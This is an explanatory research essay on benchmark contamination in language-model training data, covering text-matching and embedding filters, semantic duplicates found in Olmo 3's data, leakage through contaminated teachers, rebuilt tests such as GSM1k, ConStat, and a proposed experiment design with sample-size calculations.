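Developers usually decontaminate their training data by searching it for text that matches test items, but semantic duplicates can escape such a search.

### How filters look for test items

The most common filter looks for shared runs of words or characters. OpenAI counted a run of 13 shared words as contamination for GPT-3 and a run of 50 shared characters for GPT-4. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared the filters described in nine model reports. Every method they named was a form of text matching, and the reports that gave a length used runs of 10 to 20 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 report also mentioned a filter based on meaning but didn't explain how it worked.

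Some researchers grade the overlap instead of treating one match as proof. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a system for searching very large text collections, which takes 50-character pieces of a test item, starting at each word, and computes

η = pieces that occur in the training data / all pieces

An item is clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

Both methods can miss test items that have been reworded. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword benchmark test items. One GSM8K problem is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. In the reworded version, they produce 16 eggs each day and breakfast becomes a morning meal, but the numbers and the question stay the same. The two versions share at most four consecutive words, as in "muffins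 for her friends". If the training data contained only the reworded copy, η would be zero and the test item would count as clean.

Embeddings catch many rewordings because they represent content, but the developer has to choose how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited every subject. They tested filters on pairs of MMLU questions, half of them reworded copies and half random, and measured F1, which is 1 for a filter that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that finds no copies. One embedding model scored 0.985 on reworded sociology questions but 0.020 when the copies were in Chinese. A multilingual model handled the Chinese copies well but scored 0.111 on reworded US history questions.

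One detection method uses embeddings to shortlist similar training examples, then asks GPT-4 whether each is a copy. In its developers' test, it scored at least 0.94 in every subject, while a filter for matching runs of ten words scored 0 on all the reworded copies. The filter's zero was partly a result of how the copies were made, because the rewording procedure could check each copy with an overlap filter and try again if the filter caught it.

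Llama 2 13B's score on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3% after deliberate training on reworded versions of the whole test set. This shows how much leakage could raise a score, but it doesn't measure its effect on any real model.

Yang and colleagues also found accidental cases, including one in synthetic instruction data. CodeAlpaca contains 20,000 programming examples that an OpenAI model generated by the Self-Instruct method. Using GPT-4 as a judge, they found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems in it, 12.8% of the benchmark. One of these problems is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The OpenAI model didn't need to have memorized HumanEval to produce its version, since the exercise appears in many introductions to programming. A filter that flags such a pair doesn't show whether the teacher copied the test or the test includes a common exercise.

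Official training splits can also contain test content. The same search found 79 rewordings of MATH test problems in MATH's own training split, such as two versions of a question about how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11. GSM8K has pairs that differ only in names and numbers. In one test problem, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24, and another problem has the same setup with Diane at 30. Yang and colleagues left open whether such pairs count as contamination.

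### What GLAN's safeguards can detect

Li and colleagues used a filter to remove benchmark questions from GLAN's data, but they give no rule for near matches and mention neither embeddings nor a judge model. The filter therefore probably caught only copies with little or no change in wording.

Their check of the losses on a benchmark's two splits uses the ratio

Δ = (L_test − L_train) / L_test

On GSM8K, GLAN's ratio is (2.17 − 2.15) / 2.17 = 0.92%, and Orca 2's is (1.14 − 1.01) / 1.14 = 11.4%. WizardLM's is 4.4%, and LLaMA 2's and Mistral Instruct's are zero. GLAN's difference of 0.02 is barely larger than the rounding error in the losses, so the result is good evidence that its data didn't include much of GSM8K's training split in the original wording.

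On MATH, Orca 2's ratio was only 2.5%, but its base model, LLaMA 2, had a ratio of −2.7%. The increase of about five points is a clearer sign of exposure than the 2.5% alone. GLAN's ratio was −1.8%, close to Mistral Instruct's −2.7%, which gives no sign that GLAN was trained on the MATH training split.

But the ratio can't detect equal exposure to both splits. Suppose leaked text had lowered GLAN's loss by 0.50 on each. Without the leak, the losses would have been 2.67 and 2.65, and the ratio would have been 0.75% instead of the 0.92% Li and colleagues measured. The ratio barely changes because subtracting one loss from the other cancels any equal effect on both. Equal exposure is a realistic worry because a teacher that had memorized GSM8K could reproduce problems from either split.

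Leakage from the test split alone would be even harder to notice, because it would lower L_test and could make the ratio negative. Li and colleagues treat a negative difference as a sign that the model had no exposure.

### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely search it for reworded test items. The developers of Olmo 3 do publish theirs, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for semantic duplicates of items from four benchmarks. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

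They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in five datasets. For each test item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, they took the 100 most similar texts from each dataset. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each text duplicated the test item, and Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs it flagged. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only the closest match would have missed most of the problems with duplicates.

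Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. In a manual check, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates and 17% of the MBPP duplicates in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. However, the search examines 500 texts per item, so if the judges wrongly accepted even 1% of unrelated pairs, 99% of items would have at least one false duplicate.

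Errors of this size are unlikely to undermine the MBPP result, since about 40% of a random sample from the most similar 0.1% of texts counted as duplicates, far more than the errors could explain. The CodeForces result is less certain because the search found only a few duplicates per problem on average, though the judge never flagged an unrelated CodeForces pair as a duplicate in the manual check.

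Some of these duplicates may not be leaks. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems are different but the same algorithm solves both. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. In its supposed duplicate, the task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of numbers. The same algorithm works for both if the programmer counts each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The training example doesn't include that step, which is arguably the hardest part of the MBPP task.

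Other pairs are much closer, such as two requests to pick the even numbers out of a list. But MBPP's tasks are so basic that any large collection of programming exercises will include most of them. GLAN's computer science homework very likely contains semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks, even if GPT-4 had memorized none of the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied the published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed. The best single filter, GPT-4's 50-character rule, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates are low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and may have removed the easiest cases. Still, running another text filter over such data is unlikely to find many of the remaining duplicates.

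Decontamination can miss exact copies too. The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark the Olmo team reported scores on. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

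Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates affect scores by splitting three benchmarks in half and training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half. They tested it on the original items from that half (seen), the other half (unseen), and a control benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied reasoning traces for the training examples.

The MuSR items are long murder mysteries with two suspects, each generated from a logical outline of the clues. A semantic duplicate is a new story based on the same outline or a slightly altered one. ZebraLogic items are logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns which pet or lives in which house. For MBPP, Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote new solutions. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the score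 without training covers the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen | Unseen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories, same outlines | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Most similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
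| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded, with clues reordered and categories replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Most similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Most similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

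The clearest result is on MuSR, where the student gained about 20 points on both halves, whether it trained on exact copies or new stories, and its control score hardly moved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. But the training data contained no duplicates of the unseen half, only other murder mysteries with worked solutions by a model that scores 91.6% on this test. The gain on unseen items is therefore what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. Only a difference between the halves could show the effect of having seen particular items, and on MuSR there was almost no difference.

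Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication drives the gains, because training on the most similar non-duplicates didn't help. That comparison is weak for MuSR because they found nothing like a MuSR problem in the Olmo data they searched. The most similar texts weren't murder mysteries, so they gave the student no relevant practice.

Training on exact copies of MBPP problems looked more like memorization. The student gained 17 points on seen problems but only 2 on unseen ones, and the 2-point gain is within the margin of error. Exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles improved scores on both seen and unseen puzzles, but about half of the puzzles had already been in Olmo's training data, so many of the "unseen" ones weren't new to it. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by almost nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues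 suspect that these differed too much from the style of the test.

Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a gain of about 19 of its 164 problems. This was larger than the gain on MBPP itself, and it looks like wider transfer rather than shallow generalization. However, HumanEval may be too similar to MBPP to be a good control, since both ask for short Python functions. Exact copies lowered the HumanEval score, so the form of the data apparently mattered. The new solutions used different approaches to the same task and had an explanatory comment above each line, which probably made them better training data than the originals.

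The other two controls are too weak to show that transfer failed. The model started at 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%. If the test is far too hard for the model, its score could stay flat even if its reasoning improved. ARC-Challenge tests science, not logic puzzles. HumanEval was the only control that tested the same skill and on which the model had a reasonable score, and that score rose. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their flat controls are only weak evidence against transfer.

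### Duplicates at a realistic rate

In real training data, duplicates are mixed with a great deal of other text. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common they are from the MBPP search. About 40% of the texts in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, which gives

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. They then mixed 500 new versions of MuSR stories into 9,500 ordinary instruction examples, four for each of 125 seen items. A clean run used 10,000 ordinary examples, and a third run used exact copies in place of the new versions. The next table gives accuracy on unseen items after ten epochs, in percent.

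| Base model | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen items by 10 to 11 points over clean data in all three models. The Qwen models may have memorized some public tests before the experiment, but that would affect their clean runs as well. The Olmo result is less certain because the clean and contaminated runs scored the same after five epochs. Part of the later gap came from the clean run falling from 57.4% to 51.0%, about what guessing between two suspects would give.

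On seen items, the gains over clean data were 16.9 points for Olmo, 13.2 for Qwen3 and 15.3 for Qwen3.5. The gains on unseen items were two-thirds to three-quarters as large, so most of the improvement again came from practice on murder mysteries rather than from particular test items. Removing every duplicate of a test item would not have prevented that improvement if other mysteries of the same kind had stayed in the data.

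The contamination rate may also be less realistic than it seems. Spiesberger and colleagues took it from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo's data. Together, the duplicates make up 5% of the training set. If all 257 MBPP test tasks had duplicates at this rate, the average training example would match about 0.1 of a task. That is plausible for a collection of Python exercises but seems high for general instruction data. Harder benchmarks such as CodeForces probably have much lower rates.

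### What a count of shared words leaves out

An April 2026 audit of synthetic text was far more reassuring, but it relied on word overlap. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small language models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They then flagged every document that shared a run of ten words with an item in their benchmarks, which included GSM8K, ARC and a corrected version of MMLU. In the worst case, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents (0.057%). The rewritten text averaged 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 for the original web pages.

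Niklaus and colleagues conclude that the contamination is negligible and that rewriting doesn't increase it. That seems right for copied wording, but rewriting breaks up runs of words in any text. If a model rewords a web page that contains a GSM8K problem, the match can disappear while the problem and its solution remain. The fall from 841 to 735 could therefore reflect a change in wording alone. The audit would have missed the reworded problem about Janet's ducks for the same reason.

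The share of matching documents is also a poor guide to their effect on a score. In the MuSR experiment, duplicates of any one seen item made up 0.04% of the training data, and duplicates of all the items together made up 5%. A total of 0.057% is much less than 5%, but it could still matter if the matches were concentrated on a few test items. The audit breaks the matches down by benchmark but doesn't give the number of distinct test items they cover.

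The same limits apply to the word-overlap filters behind *NaturalReasoning* and WebInstruct, which make verbatim leaks unlikely but can't rule out semantic duplicates.

### When the teacher has trained on the test

A student can also acquire benchmark answers from a contaminated teacher without training on anything that resembles the benchmark. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, showed this by deliberately training teachers on the test questions of GPQA Diamond. They then had a student learn from the teacher on a different dataset, MedMCQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical questions. The student minimized

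L = (1 − α) · L_hard + α · L_soft

where L_hard measures its errors on the correct MedMCQA answers and L_soft measures how far its outputs are from the teacher's scores for the answer options. At α = 1 it learns only from the teacher, and at α = 0 it ignores the teacher.

The student was a two-layer version of BERT, an early and very small language model. Trained on MedMCQA without a contaminated teacher, it scored 25.76% on GPQA, about chance. With a contaminated teacher it scored 73.94%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, although its training included no GPQA questions. A two-layer BERT could not plausibly have learned graduate-level science from medical questions. When Mansurov and colleagues replaced every MedMCQA question and answer with random characters, the student still scored 49.0%. The scores the teacher assigned to meaningless text evidently passed on much of what it had learned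 from the test.

This case is extreme because the teacher had deliberately trained on the test, scoring 95.45% on it, and the student received the teacher's numerical scores for every option, whereas GLAN's student received only text. The effect was much weaker in newer models. LLaMA students with one or three billion parameters scored between 30% and 39%, although their teachers had scored 100%. Mansurov and colleagues don't give these students' starting scores, but if the students began at chance, they gained at most about 14 points, compared with 48 for BERT.

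Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up experiment using text alone in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA questions, then had them answer general requests from Dolly, an instruction dataset unrelated to the benchmark. Four students trained on those answers gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA Diamond. When the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers, the students still gained 3.2 points.

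GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so these gains amount to about ten and six questions. For one student, Mansurov and colleagues also used a clean teacher, which had not trained on GPQA. With the Dolly answers, that student gained nothing from the clean teacher and 5.1 points from the contaminated one. With the number sequences, the contaminated teacher's advantage was 1.5 points, or three questions, which could easily be chance. Text from a contaminated teacher may carry some benchmark knowledge even when the text is unrelated to the benchmark's subjects, but the effect looks small.

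It could hardly explain GLAN's 37-point gain on GSM8K. Homework questions that closely resemble test problems are a more plausible source of leakage. Comparing embeddings and having a judge model check the closest matches could find such questions, but Li and colleagues report no such search.

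## How to separate the explanations in one experiment

If researchers compare a base model only with the student trained from it, the difference in scores can combine the effects of better prompting, elicitation, practice, leakage and transfer. They could separate most of these effects by training several copies of the base model, each on data that differs from the previous copy's in one respect. Nobody seems to have run the full set of comparisons on data like GLAN's, though the studies described so far have tried many of them individually.

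### What each copy controls for

Researchers would first need a fair score for the untrained base model. They would try several prompts, with and without worked examples, because a standard prompt can work poorly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) found, for example, that the phrase "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. The researchers would choose the best prompt on questions set aside for that purpose and score every copy by the same rule. They would also draw, say, 64 answers per problem from the base model and record which problems it solves at least once. This pass@64 result isn't part of the subtraction, but it helps to interpret the gains later.

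A *format copy* of the model is trained on a few hundred very easy non-math questions, with answers in the format the scoring program requires. Any gain over the best prompt comes from habits such as putting the answer in the right place and then stopping.

A *self-trained copy* trains on the base model's own answers to the teacher's questions. Its training data should exclude questions that involve mathematics, because training on those could raise its GSM8K score even without a teacher's answers. The amount by which it outscores the format copy then shows how much the model gains from more consistently giving the kinds of answers it already tends to give.

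A *non-mathematics copy* trains on the same questions with the teacher's answers. Its lead over the self-trained copy is the gain most likely to come from general transfer. The researchers have to filter the questions by content because GLAN's food industry questions can also be arithmetic word problems. A strict filter would also remove chemistry exercises about dilution, the kind of material that might transfer, so the estimate will probably be low.

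A *clean copy* trains on data with the mathematics restored, except for semantic duplicates of GSM8K items, and the *full copy* trains on all the data. The researchers should replace any data they remove so that every copy except the format copy trains on the same amount. They could also use the split from Spiesberger and colleagues to remove duplicates for only a random half of the test items and see whether particular items mattered.

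### A worked example with invented scores

The scores in this table are invented. They start and end near GLAN's real ones.

| Model | Invented GSM8K score, % | Gain over the row above | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 42 | – | – |
| Base model, best prompt | 50 | 8 | Prompting |
| Format copy | 54 | 4 | Answer format |
| Self-trained copy | 57 | 3 | More regular use of existing ability |
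| Non-mathematics copy | 62 | 5 | Teacher's answers in other subjects |
| Clean copy | 75 | 13 | Instruction and practice in mathematics |
| Full copy | 78 | 3 | Semantic duplicates |

Scores differ by 36 points between the top and bottom rows. Of these, 15 points (42%) did not require the teacher's answers, 13 (36%) are due to mathematics questions, and 3 (8%) are due to duplicates. The remaining 5 points (14%) may be general transfer. A developer who compared only the top and bottom rows would report all 36 points as a gain without task-specific training data.

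Even those 5 points might come from elicitation, since the teacher's chemistry answers could show the student a better way to use arithmetic it already knew. If the base model solved nearly all of the student's newly solved problems at least once in 64 samples, the student has mainly become more reliable. The 13 points are also ambiguous, because the mathematics questions both teach methods and provide practice on the type of test. The researchers could separate these two effects by giving every copy the same GSM8K-style practice and testing them again, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with older and newer models.

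### Why the parts need not add up

The gains in the table add up to 36 only because each row is subtracted from the next. Adding the same ingredients in a different order could change their individual effects considerably.

Take two ingredients, worked steps and mathematics problems, again with invented scores. A copy with neither scores 50%. Adding only worked steps gives 58%, adding only mathematics problems with bare answers gives 56%, and adding both gives 78%. The separate gains are 8 and 6 points, or 14 in total, but the combined gain is 28. The interaction is

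78 − 58 − 56 + 50 = 14 points

If the researchers remove one ingredient at a time from the complete dataset, the score falls by 20 points without the mathematics and by 22 without the steps. Those losses add up to 42 points, more than the whole gain.

Ingredients can also substitute for each other. Removing semantic duplicates may leave the score unchanged if the model can learn the same methods from thousands of similar problems, and removing the similar problems may lower the score only slightly while the duplicates remain. Each ingredient then looks unimportant, although removing both would lower the score a lot.

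One solution is to average each ingredient's effect over every order of adding them, which gives its Shapley value. Here worked steps get (8 + 22) / 2 = 15 points and mathematics gets (6 + 20) / 2 = 13, which add up to 28. The values always add up to the total gain, but how they divide the interaction between ingredients is a convention, and five ingredients would require 2⁵ = 32 trained copies of the model. Training all four combinations for one or two important pairs and reporting the interaction separately is more practical.

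### Rebuilding GSM8K

The clean copy may still contain test questions that the search for duplicates missed. Researchers can avoid the search by writing a new test, since data collected earlier can't contain its questions except by coincidence. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed paid annotators three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write a new one that took a given number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and this check eliminated 689 of the 2,108 drafts. After a further quality check, the researchers selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's and called the new test GSM1k.

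The GSM1k problems closely matched those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems.

The largest drop on the new test was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, scored almost the same on both tests. Mistral 7B, GLAN's base model, fell from 39.1% to 36.4%. Zhang, Da and colleagues give a p-value of 0.078 for this drop. They describe the significance test as two-tailed, but the value matches a one-tailed test. The two-tailed value would be about 0.16, so the drop could easily be chance.

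A small drop like this is good evidence that a model didn't depend much on memorized questions. It can't rule out practice on the task type, because GSM1k tests the same type of task. For example, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, had one of the largest drops, from 82.6% to 75.4%. But it was still 39.0 points ahead of Mistral 7B on GSM1k, compared with 43.5 on GSM8K, so about 90% of the gain from specialized training remained on new questions. GLAN wasn't among the tested models, but just as much of its gain could remain on new questions and still come from practice.

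A large drop in score doesn't prove leakage either. Models that assigned GSM8K's test text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and Math-Shepherd dropped a lot despite assigning that text a fairly low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers collected data resembling the benchmark or chose their final model by its GSM8K score.

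### Contests held after a model's release

Mathematics contests supply new questions every year, so researchers don't need to imitate an old test. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 new problems from 2025, including contest problems. It also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two contests, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores predicted, and one early Qwen reasoning model scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

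A new contest can contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found this for eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most of these problems were easy, and they judged that the overlap didn't affect the overall results.

By 2026, these contests were too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on that year's AIME and HMMT, and Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues retired both from MathArena's active tests. They now take questions from newly published mathematics papers every month and retire each edition after three months. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.4% of the October 2026 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 79.8%. Models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after their release, so leakage seems to add little to these scores. The monthly questions are far too hard for a 7-billion-parameter base model,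 but the researchers still recommend the retired contests for testing smaller models and new training methods.

They also used the same process to produce instruction data. They generated almost 6,000 questions from older papers, had Qwen3.6-35B answer them, and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B on the answers. On questions from April and May 2026, the smaller model gained 2.8 points in giving final answers and 10.6 in judging whether mathematical statements were true. Leakage of the test questions is very unlikely to explain these gains. Practice could explain them, because a similar process produced the training and test questions. The 2.8-point gain is also weak evidence, because the final-answer test had only around 30 questions a month at that time, so the gain amounts to less than two questions over the two months.

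### ConStat

A rebuilt test may be harder or easier than the original, and the raw drop then misleads. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for this by using other models as a reference. They define contamination by its effect, as a score on the original test that is higher than the model's score on a similar test would predict:

δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

S(M) is model M's score on the original benchmark, and S_ref(M) is its score on the reference benchmark. The function H converts a reference score into the expected score on the original. To estimate H, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev test 20 models on both benchmarks and add an imaginary model that guesses at random. They rank the scores on each benchmark separately, pair scores of equal rank, and fit a smooth curve to the pairs. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which H converts to 37%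 on the original. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points.

They then resample both the questions and the reference models with replacement many times, recalculating δ each time. The spread of these δ values gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the model's score isn't inflated.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what kind of inflation the test can find. If GPT-4 Turbo rewords the original questions, a positive δ suggests that the tested model memorized their wording. If GPT-4 Turbo writes new questions in the same style, a positive δ suggests that the model learned particular questions. If the reference is a different benchmark for the same skill, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K, a positive δ suggests that the gain is specific to one benchmark, which is close to shallow generalization. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev advise caution with this last comparison,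 since harmless differences between two benchmarks can also produce a positive δ.

The ConStat paper tests its detection method on many deliberately contaminated versions of two models. ConStat detected 89% of the versions that had memorized wording and 98% of those that had learned particular items, while the best competing method detected 85% and 71%.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev also report high contamination in Mistral 7B. A student such as GLAN could inherit an inflated score from that model, so researchers should calculate δ for both the base model and each copy. Only an increase in δ from the base model to a copy would point to the instruction data. However, ConStat shares GSM1k's main limitation. A student that has practised thousands of word problems should also do well on newly written ones, so δ will stay near zero.

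*Gaperon* (2025) shows why reference models matter. It reports that 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data. OLMo 2 7B scored 11.0 points higher on the leaked humanities questions than on the others, but Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, had a gap of 14.2 points on the same questions. OLMo 2's gap is therefore not clear evidence that leakage raised its score, since the leaked questions may be easier or Llama may have seen them too.

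### Tests that developers set aside

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) divided their tests into a development set, which they used to make decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they didn't look at until development was over. This let them check whether they had fitted their data and settings too closely to particular benchmarks. For mathematics, they developed on GSM8K and MATH and kept the DeepMind Mathematics benchmark unseen. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did the same for their base models, keeping DeepMind Mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro and a Python test called LBPP unseen.

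The next table shows Olmo 3's lead over two other open models in percentage points. The development scores average three mathematics benchmarks and seven coding benchmarks.

| Comparison | Mathematics, development | Mathematics, unseen | Coding, development | Coding, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B over Marin 32B | 12.6 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B over OLMo 2 32B | 8.0 | 7.6 | 19.2 | 13.6 |
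| Olmo 3 7B over Marin 8B | 15.1 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B over OLMo 2 7B | 13.0 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 14.0 |

The lead is smaller on the unseen test in seven of the eight comparisons, but some of that comes from the tests' difficulty. Both 32-billion-parameter models score much lower on LBPP than on the development coding tests, which also shrinks the difference between them in points. As a percentage of Marin's score, Olmo 3's coding lead falls only slightly, from 29% on the development tests to 26% on LBPP, while its mathematics lead falls from 26% to 11%.

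Some of Olmo 3's mathematical advantage may be specific to the development benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues added a large amount of task data for mathematics and code late in the base model's training, and *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) notes that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version trained on MATH's training split. But Olmo 3's lead over OLMo 2 32B barely shrank. DeepMind Mathematics may also measure a rather different skill, since Gaperon 8B beat Olmo 3 7B on it by 34.1% to 23.7% despite scoring only 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% for Olmo 3 7B. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that gains on development tests largely carried over to unseen ones.

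Good results on an unseen test are stronger evidence of a general gain when the test differs more from the original benchmark. DeepMind Mathematics differs in kind from GSM8K because a program generates its questions, and most are bare calculations rather than word problems. MMLU-Pro is much closer to MMLU, and LBPP, like MBPP, asks for short Python programs, so good results on MMLU-Pro and LBPP are weaker evidence.

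The institute that built Olmo 3 had also used some of the "unseen" tests before. Its earlier Tülu 3 project used BIG-Bench Hard as a development benchmark and MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics as unseen tests. What the institute learned from those results could have influenced Olmo 3 even if the team didn't run the tests during Olmo 3's development.

### What makes a control benchmark usable

A control for GSM8K should require the same arithmetic in a different form, such as reading quantities from a timetable or correcting a budget. The base model's score on the control should be clearly above chance and well below the maximum. The detective stories that Spiesberger and colleagues used were too hard to meet this requirement.

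Existing scores can help researchers choose a control benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 models and grouped benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. A control from the same group as GSM8K probably measures a related ability, but its questions must look different from GSM8K's, or the control only repeats the original test.

The researchers should also check that training can raise the control score, for example by training one extra copy of the model on material written in the control's own format. If that copy doesn't improve, a flat control score for the other copies is no evidence against transfer.

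### How many questions, runs and base models

In the invented example, general transfer was worth five points. To detect such a difference, the researchers should give both copies the same questions. If exactly one copy is right on a share q of the questions and the true difference is d, the number of questions they need is about

n = 7.84 × (q − d²) / d²

The factor 7.84, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With q = 0.20 and d = 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 questions. If each copy answered different questions and scored around 60%, each would need about 1,500 questions. GSM8K is large enough for this comparison. With the same q, a difference would have to be about 10 points to be detected reliably on HumanEval's 164 problems, and about 20 points on the 30 problems of one AIME.

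Repeated attempts at the same problems don't fully replace new problems. Balunovic and colleagues treat four attempts per problem as independent, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points for a model that scores 50% on a 30-problem contest. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a given problem, the extra attempts add no information about how it would do on other problems, and the standard error is 9.1 points.

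Training also varies by chance, for example with the order of the data. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s points, and the researchers train each copy r times, they need

2s² / r + 10,000 × (q − d²) / n ≤ (5 / 2.8)²

With 1,000 questions, two runs per copy are enough if s is 1 point, but seven are needed if s is 2 points. With 2,000 questions, which GSM8K and GSM1k together would provide, four runs are enough even if s is 2 points. One or two extra runs would be sensible because the researchers also have to estimate s from these few runs. Detecting a three-point effect, like that of the duplicates in the example, would take almost three times as many questions and runs.

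To show whether the result holds for other base models, the experiment needs to test other model families rather than repeat runs of Mistral 7B. If the teacher's answers had no consistent effect, and each family were equally likely to gain or lose, three families would all gain one time in eight, and five would all gain one time in 32, or about 3%. Five families is therefore a reasonable minimum for a general claim, and at least one should have public pretraining data.

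Training all five copies four times in five families would take 100 runs. The researchers could reduce this to 52 by training the self-trained and non-mathematics copies in every family (40 runs) and the other three in only one family (12 runs). They could also use 500,000 questions per run instead of 10 million, since Yuan and colleagues found large differences between datasets at that size.
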